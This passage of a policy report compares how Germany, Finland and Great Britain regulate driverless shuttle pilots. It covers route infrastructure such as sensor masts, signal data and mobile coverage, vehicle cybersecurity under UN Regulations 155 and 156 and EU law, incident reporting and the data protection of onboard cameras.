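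Authorities consider some other features when they assess a route, without applying a fixed rule. The rest are needed only by particular vehicles, which their manufacturers could redesign to work without those features. For example, if a shuttle works only where traffic lights transmit their state, changing the law would not remove that technical limitation.

The table covers driverless operation in Germany, trials on test plates in Finland and Britain's 2026 pilot scheme. "Assessed" means the authority can consider the item as part of the evidence for a route.

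| | Germany | Finland | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane width and markings | Assessed, but the law requires the vehicle to cope with worn markings | Assessed | Assessed |
| Parked cars | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed |
| Junctions | Assessed, with a legal safety margin for giving way | Assessed | Assessed |
| Safe places to stop | The law requires the vehicle to find one | Assessed | Assessed |
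| Signals that transmit their state | Manufacturer's need | Manufacturer's need | Manufacturer's need |
| Satellite positioning | Manufacturer's need | Manufacturer's need, assessed if the vehicle relies on it | Manufacturer's need, assessed if the vehicle relies on it |
| Detailed driving map | Manufacturer's need | Manufacturer's need | Manufacturer's need |
| Mobile coverage | Required by law | Assessed, and essential if the driver is outside the vehicle | Assessed, and the operator must prove that the connection is reliable |

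In British trials with a safety driver, the organisers assess the route themselves. In Germany, a manufacturer's requirement can become a legal condition. If the operating permit states that the vehicle needs traffic signals that transmit data, the state authority may approve only streets that have them.

### Lanes, parked vans and places to stop

Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) does not define what an operating area must look like, because the legislature wanted to allow many kinds, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). In February 2024 the transport ministry published a guide with assessment criteria to make approvals more uniform. The guide is only a recommendation, which helps explain Bitkom's demand for binding guidance.

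The AFGBV, the ordinance on driverless operation, mostly requires the vehicle to cope with the road as it is. The vehicle must recognise missing, damaged or misleading markings and signs, especially after storms, and adjust its path and speed. It must also allow for rain, smoke and potholes, and stop if it cannot continue safely. A city therefore does not have to repaint every line before a shuttle can run. A manufacturer may still propose new markings or signs, or a smaller operating area, to reduce a risk it has identified.

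Parked vehicles caused more trouble in Hamburg than worn road markings. HafenCity has few places to stop, and delivery vans often double-park there. Hochbahn's *Projektabschluss für HEAT* (2021) names illegal parking and delivery vans as the most frequent reason for manual intervention in the HEAT shuttle's early phases. Engineers then automated overtaking and evasive manoeuvres, which Hochbahn considered a major improvement. Vehicle law had not caused the problem, and more loading bays or stricter parking enforcement might also have helped.

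A driverless vehicle also needs somewhere to stop when something fails. German law requires the safest possible place, and a defective vehicle may drive there only at walking pace. At 5 km/h, it would take almost two and a half minutes to reach a lay-by 200 metres away, while traffic queues behind it. On a street with parked cars on both sides, the safest possible place may be the traffic lane itself. An operator that chooses a route with frequent bus stops or lay-bys will block the road less often.

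### Positioning and maps

A shuttle two metres wide, centred in a three-metre lane, has half a metre on each side. A positioning error of one metre would put part of it in the next lane or on the pavement. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, particularly between tall buildings, so shuttles usually combine it with other sources of position data.

The HEAT shuttle used a high-definition (HD) map from the city of Hamburg that was accurate to a few centimetres. Siemens' *HEAT begins passenger operation* (2020) explains that the shuttle overlaid this map with information from its own sensors and the roadside equipment to find its position and any deviation from the ideal one.

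None of this equipment is a general legal requirement. The AFGBV requires a driverless vehicle to record its position on certain occasions, to five decimal places of a degree (about a metre). It does not specify how the vehicle must find that position.

The digital map that a German keeper must submit for approval of an operating area differs from the HD map. The digital map shows the authority which streets the service will use. It does not need to help the vehicle drive, so an operator could submit an accurate one even if its vehicle used no stored map.

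A driving map also goes out of date. If roadworks move a kerb, someone has to notice the change, survey it and send the update to the vehicle. Hamburg joined EDDY, a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, to build a shared platform for static and changing map data. *CCAM in Hamburg* (2023), a presentation by the city's roads agency, LSBG, describes the platform as open to all users on equal terms. Developers would not each have to survey the same streets, but an error in the shared data could affect several fleets at once.

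### HEAT's sensor masts

HEAT combined the vehicle's sensors, roadside equipment and a control centre. A presentation published by SIP-adus (2021), a Japanese research programme on automated driving, lists ten lidar sensors, eight radar sensors and five cameras on the vehicle. Siemens Mobility developed the roadside system, and Hamburg Verkehrsanlagen (HHVA), a city-owned company, installed and operated it.

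Masts with lidar and radar sensors monitored the road from above. If a lorry blocked the shuttle's view of a cyclist at a junction, a mast could detect the cyclist and send the position to the shuttle by radio. Separate roadside units at the traffic lights sent the shuttle the current and upcoming signal phases. According to Siemens, the shuttle could therefore pass the lights without action by the onboard attendant.

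The main argument for the masts was speed. Siemens' *HEAT* explains that the shuttle had to reach 50 km/h in ordinary traffic and that this made supplementary equipment along the route necessary. The physics supports the argument, because braking distance rises with the square of speed:

*d = v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the speed and *a* the rate of braking. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the AFGBV assumes braking at 2.4 metres per second squared in one of its collision tests. At that rate a shuttle needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 40 metres from 50 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. At 50 km/h it therefore needs information about a hidden cyclist much earlier.

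However, HEAT carried passengers at no more than 25 km/h, half the target. Hochbahn's *The future is self-driving* says the masts allowed higher speeds than other projects managed, but the project did not test them in passenger service at the speed for which it had considered them necessary.

The control centre assigned the vehicle its stops and monitored the journey. Its staff could also send commands when traffic required it. An attendant and a technical specialist rode along during the first passenger tests in 2020, so those tests did not show whether the control centre could have managed without staff on board.

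### The TAVF test track

Hamburg built its second system, TAVF, for any developer to use. It is a test track for automated and connected driving on ordinary streets in the city centre. By November 2018, the city had upgraded four of the 37 traffic lights it planned to equip along about nine kilometres, according to Stadt Hamburg's *Dokumentation der öffentlichen Informationsveranstaltung*, the record of a public meeting held that month.

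By the end of 2021, Hamburg had equipped more than 50 traffic lights and a bascule bridge that connected TAVF to the HEAT route. Together the two tracks were over twelve kilometres long. *TAVF test track* reports more than 5,000 test drives since the launch, with more than 16 research institutions, vehicle manufacturers and technology companies using the track. These figures show demand for the track but not how well the vehicles drove, because a test drive could be short and include any number of interventions.

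A TAVF roadside unit mainly sends vehicles the traffic light's current state and its next change. With four seconds' notice of a red light, a shuttle can slow down gently instead of waiting to brake until its camera detects the change. The units also send warnings about roadworks and vulnerable road users. The fire brigade began testing priority at traffic lights in autumn 2021.

TAVF's signal equipment is easier to extend to a whole city than HEAT's sensor masts. A traffic light already has a controller that sets its phases, so the roadside unit only has to transmit them, whereas a mast has to interpret moving traffic correctly. In 2023 LSBG planned to make roadside units standard at all of Hamburg's roughly 1,730 traffic lights. It announced no similar standard for sensor masts.

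### Helsinki and Tampere

Helsinki's early shuttles followed programmed routes in mixed traffic. Forum Virium Helsinki mentioned no roadside sensors when it announced the 2020 Pasila trial. The planned top speed in Pasila was higher than HEAT's, but the two speeds are not directly comparable because the Pasila vehicles had a separate lane for part of the loop and carried no passengers at first.

A trial in Tampere shows how a Finnish tester assesses a route. Roboride ran small automated buses around Hiedanranta during the Covid-19 pandemic, with a safety driver in or near the vehicle. It prepared the safety assessment with VTT, a Finnish research centre. The team examined the route in detail, measured signal coverage and watched how other people used the streets. The assessment report was about 100 pages long.

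The assessment for the test permit covered how far ahead the vehicle could detect an obstacle, how it determined its position and what difficulties the surroundings posed. If a vehicle's sensors could not see round a dark corner, VTT saw two options, adding sensors or leaving out that part of the route. Finnish law requires neither, and although Traficom can ask how the tester will deal with the corner, the tester can choose the cheaper solution if it is safe.

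The vehicles' error correction system also needed a telecommunications link. This probably refers to the correction data that makes satellite positioning accurate enough for a vehicle to keep to its lane. A shuttle may therefore need mobile coverage even when nobody is supervising it remotely.

### Milton Keynes

Milton Keynes focused on mapping, communications and a control room. The city council announced that StreetCAV would install the connectivity and other infrastructure needed for shuttles, robots and drones. euRobotics lists the telecommunications group BT and the wireless equipment maker CableFree among the partners.

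The team mapped the city centre before it put the shuttles on the streets. Greener Highways' *Green Light for Extended Self-Driving Shuttle Trials in Milton Keynes* reports that the partners had to map the new section too when the follow-up project, StreetCAV Plus, lengthened the route. A shuttle that depends on a detailed map needs a survey and tests before it can use another street, even if no authority requires them, whereas a conventional bus can start as soon as its driver learns the route.

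Fixing the weak Wi-Fi of March 2026 would help the control room, but reducing the interventions at traffic lights would require lights that transmit data to the shuttle.

### What the pilots measured

The published results are thin, considering how much equipment the cities installed.

| Pilot | Vehicles and period | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAT, Hamburg, 2021 | One prototype, two months | Up to 25 km/h | Nearly 1,400 riders on a 1.8 km route with five stops |
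| FABULOS, Helsinki, 2020 | Three vehicles, at least 50 days planned | Up to 40 km/h planned | Launch announcement only |
| Roboride, Tampere | Small automated buses, six weeks | About 20 km/h | No incidents or near misses |
| StreetCAV, Milton Keynes, 2026 | Ohmio shuttles, public rides in March | Designed for under 24 km/h | Staff intervened at some junctions with traffic lights |

HEAT could carry only three passengers at a time because of the pandemic. If every trip had been full, 1,400 passengers would have taken about 470 trips, or roughly eight a day. The real number was probably higher, but the evidence comes from one vehicle on one short loop. The prototype also needed frequent maintenance. Hochbahn said this rarely disrupted the service because its partners had staff in Hamburg, but a commercial operator could not count on having the developers nearby.

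Hochbahn named double-parked vans as the main cause of interventions but did not report the number of interventions or their rate per kilometre. Maximum speeds are a poor guide to journey times. A shuttle that drove HEAT's whole loop at 25 km/h and waited 30 seconds at each of the five stops would average about 16 km/h, and traffic lights and braking would lower that further.

The Tampere service had no incidents, which is encouraging, but it ran for only six weeks. If it covered 1,800 kilometres, then by a common statistical rule of thumb, zero incidents would still be compatible with a true rate of one every 600 kilometres. No bus company would accept that rate, and a longer trial would be needed to rule it out.

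None of these accounts gives the number of days lost to weather. Helsinki's 2019 and 2020 pilots also provide little evidence about snow, because almost none of their planned operation fell in winter. Tampere's line 301 ran through a winter, but a low number of weather-related interventions there would mean little without the number of days the buses stayed in the depot. VTT notes that a tester has to decide in advance which weather suits the vehicle, so the worst days may never appear in the driving data.

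### Communications for remote supervision

Mobile coverage is the clearest legal requirement in Germany. The StVG requires "sufficiently stable" radio links, but this wording sets no minimum data rate or maximum delay, so the keeper has no fixed figure to meet when proving that the link works throughout the operating area.

The connection quality needed depends on what the person at the other end does. A German supervisor only approves manoeuvres for a stationary vehicle, so a one-second delay is mainly a nuisance. Driving a shuttle remotely at 24 km/h is harder because the shuttle travels more than three metres in half a second, and the driver, who sees its earlier position, has to anticipate where it will be.

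A mobile network can also have good coverage but too little capacity. The Pasila route ran past an exhibition centre, where the network might carry several video streams easily on a quiet morning but could slow down in the afternoon with thousands of visitors using it. An operator that measures the signal only once may miss this, so it should repeat the measurements at busy times.

In a resolution on transport automation, the Finnish Government under Prime Minister Sanna Marin considered 4G networks sufficient for the needs of the time. It expected demand for capacity and reliability to grow quickly, and thought busy stretches of road would probably need faster 5G. Most gaps in coverage were on quiet roads in northern Finland, but there were also some on main roads between towns. These gaps are therefore less of a problem for a driverless city shuttle than for a driverless long-distance coach.

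In a Finnish or British trial with a safety driver on board, a short gap in mobile coverage need not stop the vehicle. If the driver is in a control room instead, nobody can take over during the gap. An operator can therefore run a trial for months with a connection that would be inadequate once the driver leaves the vehicle.

### Who should pay and who should certify

Public money has paid for much of the equipment so far. Germany's transport ministry and the EU supported TAVF. StreetCAV's grant came from an £18.5 million British programme that funded 13 projects. The grant covered the whole service, so dividing it by the number of junctions would not give the cost of the communications equipment at each one.

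The case for public funding is strongest for equipment that many people use. A roadside unit at a traffic light can serve buses, fire engines and shuttles from several manufacturers. LSBG is working on a system that gives buses priority according to how late or how full they are. If a manufacturer owned the units, it could charge competitors for access or deny them access. City ownership avoids this problem, and the city already maintains the traffic lights.

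The Finnish Government decided that large investments in roads for automation were premature and preferred measures that also benefit conventional traffic. Sensor masts on a two-kilometre loop are harder to justify than such measures, since they may help only one operator. The government also wanted better data on municipal streets, and it wanted private companies to build mobile networks on market terms. This policy is sensible while Finland does not yet know which vehicles will arrive. However, relying on the market could leave small operators waiting for coverage on routes that telecommunications companies have no commercial reason to improve.

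Hesse (2023), in a presentation for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), argued that automated vehicles are not necessarily cheaper than conventional ones. Savings on drivers have to cover more expensive vehicles, inspections, software, the control centre and possibly telecommunications. A shuttle service may look profitable only because a city has paid for its masts, so a fair comparison with an ordinary bus should include their cost.

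The AFGBV allows external systems to support a vehicle's sensors, and the manufacturer must include its sensors in the safety concept. The regulation creates no separate certificate for a roadside mast, so the KBA can examine the mast as part of the vehicle's application. The state authority later checks whether the streets meet the operating permit's requirements.

With this arrangement, two manufacturers may have to prove separately that the same mast is reliable. A single certificate from the city or an independent laboratory would save work, but it could not show that the mast is safe enough for every vehicle. A half-second delay in detecting a pedestrian may be harmless if a shuttle uses the mast only to plan a smoother stop, but dangerous if it relies on the mast before entering a junction. A workable compromise would be to certify the mast's measured performance once and let each manufacturer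 show that its vehicle can operate safely within those limits.

### Whether newer vehicles still need masts

Developers of newer vehicles can argue that a system that depends on masts will never operate beyond its test route. The KBA's permit for the HOLON urban covers ordinary roads throughout Germany, but the permit would be of little use if the vehicle needed a mast at every junction. Hamburg's ALIKE trial also covers a far larger area than HEAT's loop.

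Even better on-board sensors cannot see through a lorry, so a vehicle without outside help has to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might be hidden, as a careful human driver does. On most streets, roadside masts mainly allow a shuttle to drive faster at the same level of safety. That may be worth the cost at a few blind junctions on a busy route, but equipping a whole district to save a few seconds at each corner probably would not be.

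Hochbahn said in 2021 that later projects would have to assess whether roadside equipment was necessary and feasible over larger areas. Germany's economics ministry was still funding research on such equipment in 2025. SONAH's *Safe use of automated shuttle vehicles in urban traffic* (2026) is the final report of a project that ended in November 2025 and dealt with networked infrastructure for shuttles.

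Signal data is more likely to last. A camera can usually read a traffic light, but low sun or a bus in front can hide the light, and a camera cannot show when it will change. The radio message is therefore a useful second source even for a capable vehicle. Because the vehicle can rely on its camera or stop if the message fails, the data is much easier to include in a safety case than a mast on which the vehicle depends completely.

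### When the operator does not control the signal

An operator may depend on traffic lights owned by the city, maps from a public agency and a mobile network run by a private company. If one of these fails, the operator's permission may be at risk even if its vehicle works properly.

Under German law, approval of an operating area gives the keeper no right to expect that the area will remain available or that conditions will stay the same. The keeper must report relevant changes to the authority without delay. If the operating permit requires signal transmission and the city switches off a roadside unit for repairs, the authority can suspend the approval, as it can during roadworks. If the change is permanent and makes operation unsafe, the authority must revoke the approval.

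The rule for the radio link is stricter. The authority must revoke the approval if it learns that remote deactivation or the approval of manoeuvres is no longer guaranteed. Its power to suspend the approval covers temporary changes to the road infrastructure but does not expressly cover the mobile network. An authority is unlikely to revoke an approval over an hour's outage, especially as the vehicle must stop by itself when the link fails. But a keeper has a serious legal problem if its only network provider leaves a lasting gap in coverage, and a second provider would be an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

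In Hamburg, HHVA ran HEAT's roadside equipment and the city's transport ministry approves operating areas, so an operator would deal mainly with city bodies. The operator should still get a contract that covers repair times, notice of maintenance and changes to the data format. Without one, a routine update to a traffic light could make the shuttle's software misread the light.

Finland and Great Britain do not approve streets separately, so operators have no such approval to lose, but their evidence can still become out of date. The Finnish Government expects automated transport systems to handle communication outages safely, and a lasting loss of coverage could count as a significant change that the tester must report to Traficom. In the British pilot scheme of 2026, it would be wise for the operator to agree to report mobile network changes to VCA, because a provider can invalidate the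 coverage measurements in the safety case by altering its masts or frequencies.

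## Cybersecurity and data protection requirements

Full mobile coverage along a shuttle's route does not prevent unauthorised people from sending messages to the vehicle. This matters less on a conventional bus, because a driver can see that something is wrong and stop. A driverless bus gets its software from the manufacturer's servers, takes instructions from a control room and may receive data from traffic lights. If an outsider can alter any of these, the security fault also makes the bus unsafe. The buses in a fleet usually run the same software, so one fault may affect them all.

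German law requires a driverless vehicle to stop if someone gains unauthorised access to its link with the technical supervisor. This protects the passengers, but an intruder could disrupt the city by triggering the stop on every driverless bus. Regulators therefore also ask how the manufacturer keeps intruders out and how quickly it would detect one.

### UN Regulation 155: security of the vehicle

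UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find, treat and monitor security risks. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), limits the certificate to three years. The approval authority can check the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer that loses its certificate may also lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

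The manufacturer then needs an approval for each vehicle type. It must identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes external systems that interact with the vehicle. An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, including staff who abuse their access to servers, forged messages from roadside equipment, and corrupted or blocked software updates. For a shuttle like HEAT in Hamburg, the assessment would have to cover the sensor masts and traffic lights.

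The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out a listed threat or did not test its own measures sufficiently.

Until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and new weaknesses, report to the authority at least once a year, and deal with serious problems within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. Because these duties last so long, a city that buys from a small company should ask who would supply security updates if the company closed.

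Like the new UN rules on automated driving systems (ADS), Regulation 155 relies heavily on judgement. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), describes the agency's approach as an audit that includes interviews. UNECE has a procedure to keep approval authorities' decisions consistent. Before granting its first approval, each authority must show the others its methods and minimum standards. The others can comment, and if the authorities disagree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation.

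Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so they have to pass its requirements on to software developers and sensor suppliers through contracts. This is harder for a small shuttle maker than for Volkswagen, because a large supplier has little reason to change its product for an order of 20 vehicles.

### UN Regulation 156: control of updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. This is because an update may affect other systems that an authority has already approved, according to the recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022). For example, new software that makes a shuttle brake more gently could lengthen its stopping distance beyond the distance measured during approval.

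The manufacturer must record which vehicles an update is for, whether it is compatible with them, and whether it changes anything covered by the approval. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering. The records also help the operator, because vehicles running different software versions may behave differently at the same junction.

Controls on software updates can delay urgent security fixes. Under Germany's ordinance on driverless operation (AFGBV), the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must approve even an urgent fix before it is used. If intruders were already exploiting a flaw, the operator might have to take its buses out of service until the KBA approved the fix. In the British pilot scheme of 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and each company agree which changes need advance notice, so they can plan for emergencies.

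### Which vehicles must comply

Regulations 155 and 156 both apply to passenger vehicles from cars to large buses (category M), goods vehicles and trailers. Regulation 156 also covers agricultural vehicles. Regulation 155 now extends to motorcycles and light four-wheeled vehicles (category L), so it could cover very small automated pods. Within category L, VCA's summary still lists only light four-wheeled vehicles with Level 3 automation or higher, but the 2025 text has no such restriction.

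Driverless shuttles can currently get EU type approval only as a small series. The European Commission's table of requirements for driverless small-series vehicles drops many rules that assume a human driver and includes special versions of the rules on braking and steering. For example, a shuttle without a driver's seat needs no mirrors or windscreen wipers. However, the two regulations on protection against cyberattacks and control of software updates still apply in full.

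Ordinary small-series vehicles get more relief. For some of them, the cyberattack rule applies only if the vehicle has lane keeping, adaptive cruise control or a similar system. Their manufacturers also had until July 2024 to comply for new types and until July 2026 for all new vehicles. The article granting this extra time does not mention the table for driverless vehicles.

The position is different for vehicles on trial, because most of them do not have full approval.

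| Vehicle | Regulations 155 and 156 |
|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle with EU small-series approval | Both apply in full |
| German test permit | The approval of the base vehicle determines how far they apply, and the KBA can waive the AFGBV's own IT security rules |
| Finnish test plates | No type approval needed, so neither applies directly |
| British trial with a safety driver | Apply only through ordinary vehicle approval |
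| British pilot scheme of 2026 | Assessors use both as benchmarks |

A recent van already meets Regulation 155, but the computers and sensors that a German developer adds when converting it may weaken its protection. The KBA can exempt the test vehicle from the AFGBV's requirement for an IT security concept. The developer must still show that its technology is up to date, taking into account the Road Traffic Act's technical requirements for driverless vehicles, so the KBA can ask about security.

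The date Regulation 155 became compulsory in Great Britain is less clear. *UN R155 compliance*, a page from the vehicle security vendor VicOne, gives 1 June 2026 for new vehicle types. VCA's page, updated ten days before that date, lists only EU dates. A British applicant should confirm the date with VCA, but the pilot scheme uses the regulation as a benchmark in any case.

### What German law adds

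Under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act, the manufacturer must prove that the vehicle's electronics and any electronic systems connected to the vehicle are secure against attack throughout development and operation. If Hochbahn ran a control room for driverless HOLON shuttles, HOLON would still have to show that the link and the connected equipment were secure. The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment and prove that the radio links are secure enough for driverless operation.

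The AFGBV requires the vehicle authority (KBA) to involve the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) when it examines the IT security concept. Once the vehicles are on the market, the KBA can also demand access to their software and algorithms.

Specific rules apply to information that reaches the vehicle from outside, such as from a server or a roadside sensor. The manufacturer must analyse the threats, address them with effective measures and ensure that data arrives intact, from the right sender and when needed. The ordinance recommends that a single secure control unit handle this data. A shuttle that relies on sensor masts can comply, but each additional data source gives its manufacturer more to protect and document.

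The keeper (the company that runs the vehicle) must provide suitable rooms and IT systems for the technical supervisor. The ordinance does not specify which locks, cameras or visitor rules a control room needs. The manufacturer must hand over the IT security documentation when it delivers a vehicle, and the keeper can use this to decide how to protect its own systems. For remote driving, which Germany regulates separately, the keeper must submit its own IT security concept.

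### What Britain asks of the operator

The Department for Transport examines the operator's own security much more closely. Applicants to the 2026 pilot scheme must assess themselves against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the National Cyber Security Centre developed for organisations that run essential services. The framework covers managing security risks, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds.

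Operators assess their own cybersecurity using a template from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). Because an operator might overrate itself, it must include supporting evidence that assessors can check. Officials may also ask for a diagram showing how information travels between the vehicle and the control room. Assessors also look for remote services that could endanger the vehicles.

The department expects more detail from an operator with many vehicles or extensive control over them. The same principle applies to individual jobs, which carry more risk if the person can control the vehicle, override a safety or security system, advise on its path, see passengers on camera or speak to them.

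Staff in the Milton Keynes control room had several of these powers in March 2026, including remote driving. Those rides were outside the pilot scheme, but its guidance would class the same jobs as high-risk. If Ohmio limited its staff to giving advice, as the scheme requires, an intruder who took over a workstation could do less harm, and the company's case would be easier to make.

Applicants must consider the risk that an attacker comes from inside the organisation. For operational staff, the guidance suggests criminal record checks, and the government may set further requirements for people with a very high degree of influence over the vehicle. Operators also need a policy on where staff work, including whether they may work from home. A supervisor's kitchen would rarely pass the tests for premises, which include:

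- high-risk systems out of easy reach of public areas
- electronic records of who enters secure areas
- escorts for cleaners and visitors without authorisation
- alarms, and cameras sharp enough to identify a person
- plans for power cuts, fire and bad weather, including a safe shutdown.

Premises and staff checks apply to depots and customer support centres as well as the control room. If one company holds the vehicle special order (VSO) and another the passenger permit, the department expects the permit holder to meet the operator security requirements too. A booking app is one of the risks the permit holder must consider, because the app holds customer information and communicates with the service.

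A British trial with a safety driver needs no assessment under the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). This is easier to justify when the driver is in the vehicle than when the driver is remote and depends on the connection.

### What Traficom asks for

The Finnish rules for test plates do not treat cybersecurity as a separate subject. The application documents that Ellner and colleagues listed for 2018 were a general description, the vehicles' technical specifications, the roads to be used, proof of insurance and an explanation of how the tester would ensure safety. Section 116a of the Vehicles Act now requires more, including information on the automation systems and data collection, but still has no heading for cybersecurity.

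Traficom can raise cybersecurity when it discusses safety with the applicant. A few questions may be enough for a shuttle that travels at 10 km/h with a safety driver on board. Finnish law also allows the driver to work from a control room, where they can control the vehicle only through a radio link. In that case, a separate cybersecurity section in the application would be worthwhile, even if a small developer needed only a few pages to complete it.

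Finland's planned act on automated vehicles would probably add few cybersecurity requirements for the vehicle itself. In their 2024 memorandum, Miettinen and colleagues devote only about a page to cybersecurity and software updates, and explain that their proposals do not cover technical vehicle rules. EU type-approval rules would continue to govern vehicle security. The proposed licence for remote management centres would be the obvious way for Traficom to check staff access and IT systems, as the British authorities do. The memorandum was preliminary, so the bill may differ.

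### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Directive 2022/2555, known as NIS2, is one of two general EU cybersecurity laws that also affect driverless services. It covers organisations in important sectors, and member states had to put it into national law by 17 October 2024. Finland's act took effect in April 2025, with Traficom supervising transport, and Germany's followed in December 2025.

For road transport, NIS2 lists road authorities that control traffic and operators of "intelligent transport systems", a broad term for information and communication technology in road transport. It does not list bus companies, but a company that directs driverless buses from a control room could count as an operator of such a system. Motor vehicle manufacturers appear in a separate part of the directive.

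NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. A small independent shuttle developer may therefore be exempt, but a subsidiary of a large group usually has to include the group's figures. MOIA belongs to Volkswagen and is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

Companies covered by NIS2 must manage risks in their own systems and supply chains, prepare for incidents and make senior managers responsible for security. These duties are similar in purpose to the British CAF assessment, but they apply to the whole company, whether or not it seeks permission to run a driverless bus.

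The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The act excludes products covered by the EU's General Safety Regulation for vehicles. IGARR's *EU* (2025), a notice about security rules for motorcycles, explains that legislators excluded these products because the General Safety Regulation already made Regulation 155 compulsory.

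The Cyber Resilience Act's exclusion for vehicles and their parts probably does not cover roadside units or control-room software. A city ordering new equipment for its traffic lights should expect the supplier to comply with the Act from late 2027. A shuttle might then be subject to different security rules from the unit that sends it signal data.

Neither EU law applies to a service in Milton Keynes, but a British company must follow the Cyber Resilience Act for digital equipment it sells in the EU.

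### Who reports an attack, and when

| Rule | Who reports | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturer | No fixed deadline for a single attack | At least once a year |
| German Road Traffic Act | Vehicle manufacturer | Without delay | No fixed schedule |
| NIS2 | Company covered by the directive | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours | Final report a month after the fuller notice |
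| British pilot scheme of 2026 | Company running the service | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Report within 30 days, and periodic reports on vehicle security |

In Germany, a manufacturer that discovers tampering with the vehicle or its electronics, particularly through the radio links, must immediately tell the KBA and the state authority and take the necessary countermeasures. The state authority can then decide whether the buses should keep running.

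The British reporting duty covers suspected as well as confirmed attacks. For vehicles, it also covers newly found vulnerabilities, so a company cannot wait until somebody exploits one. The Department for Transport accepts an incomplete first report made in good faith, which is sensible because a company often knows very little in the first three days. A company that fails to report could lose its VSO.

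Safety occurrences have a shorter reporting deadline of 24 hours. If a shuttle brakes without reason and hits a cyclist, the operator should report the collision within that time, even if it does not yet know whether someone interfered with the software. If an attacker also copied video of passengers, data protection law may require a third notice, to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), within 72 hours.

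### Cameras inside and outside

A shuttle's sensors record people who have not agreed to take part in a pilot. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an image of a recognisable person is personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis to process it.

Ellner and colleagues advised operators to store only movement data that cannot be used to identify anyone. This suits the ordinary use of outside cameras, because the ADS needs only a pedestrian's position and speed for a few seconds to avoid them, not an image of their face. HEAT's roadside masts used lidar and radar, which reveal much less about a person's identity than video does.

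Cameras inside the vehicle are harder to reconcile with this advice. The Department for Transport expects CCTV or another form of monitoring in the passenger compartment. A permit holder must keep records of safety incidents for at least three years and, where data protection law allows, make the data available to victims.

An operator can reduce this conflict by overwriting routine video after a short time and keeping only the footage from around an incident. Staff in Tampere's monitoring centre can help passengers over the live video link even if the operator keeps no recording. The operator should tell passengers whether the video is only watched live or also stored, since many people would accept being watched for safety but object to having their conversations stored.

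Consent is only one possible legal basis for processing passengers' personal data in a booking system. Ellner and colleagues held in 2018 that it was required, but Kleemann and Arzt (2023), in *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz*, also examine contracts, statutory duties and legitimate interests. An operator needs a passenger's pick-up point to provide the ride, so a contract is a natural basis for using it, but selling it to an advertiser would need a different justification.

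### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of how a planned use of data could harm people and what the organisation will do about it. The GDPR requires one where the risk is likely to be high. The ICO considers this to be the case for automated vehicles, so the Department for Transport strongly advises operators to consider their obligation to carry one out. If the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards, the operator may have to consult the ICO before starting.

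In Germany, the AFGBV requires the manufacturer to include an impact assessment in its security concept for the vehicle's data store, and to assess communication with other vehicles and roadside equipment. The data protection authority responsible for the manufacturer examines these assessments, while the KBA and BSI deal with IT security. One application can therefore involve three authorities with different priorities. For example, the data protection authority may want the vehicle to store less data, while the KBA needs enough to understand a failure.

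Pilots with several partners, such as StreetCAV, also have to agree before the first ride on who is responsible for the data, so that a passenger who wants a copy of a video knows whom to ask.

### Driving data that the keeper must store

Germany requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store detailed driving data. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lists 13 categories, including the vehicle's identification number and position, its speed and acceleration, the times when the ADS was on, approved manoeuvres, the software version, the weather and the quality of the network connection. The keeper must also store commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside.

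The duty applies on particular occasions, such as when the technical supervisor intervenes, or when the vehicle has an accident or near miss, swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, or has its operation disrupted. The data can help to explain security incidents as well as collisions. If a shuttle stopped for no visible reason, the record of external commands would help investigators work out whether the control room, a faulty program or an intruder had stopped it.

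The list does not include passengers' names, but position and time can identify someone when combined with a booking. The risk depends on the service. On HEAT's five-stop loop, a position showed little more than which part of HafenCity the shuttle had reached. An on-demand van with one passenger may stop near that person's home at night, and the AFGBV requires positions accurate to about a metre.

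Under the AFGBV, only the KBA and the authority responsible for the operating area may collect the data, and only to check that the operator still meets the conditions of its approval. The KBA cannot waive the section on data storage, even for a test vehicle.

An expert statement to the Bundestag on the draft of section 1g favoured having a neutral body collect the data, anonymise it and pass it to those entitled to it. It also proposed continuous wireless transmission from a sample of vehicles, so that authorities would not have to request the data. A neutral body would prevent a company from controlling the evidence about its own failures. But a central collection would be an attractive target for attackers, and continuous transmission would create another connection to protect.

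Finland does not require testers to record driving data, so they have less to store and secure. Britain expects the automated driving system (ADS) to record data on its safety performance. It also asks operators to sign an agreement to share non-personal data with the government, which may pass it to researchers and councils.

### Are the demands too heavy for small manufacturers?

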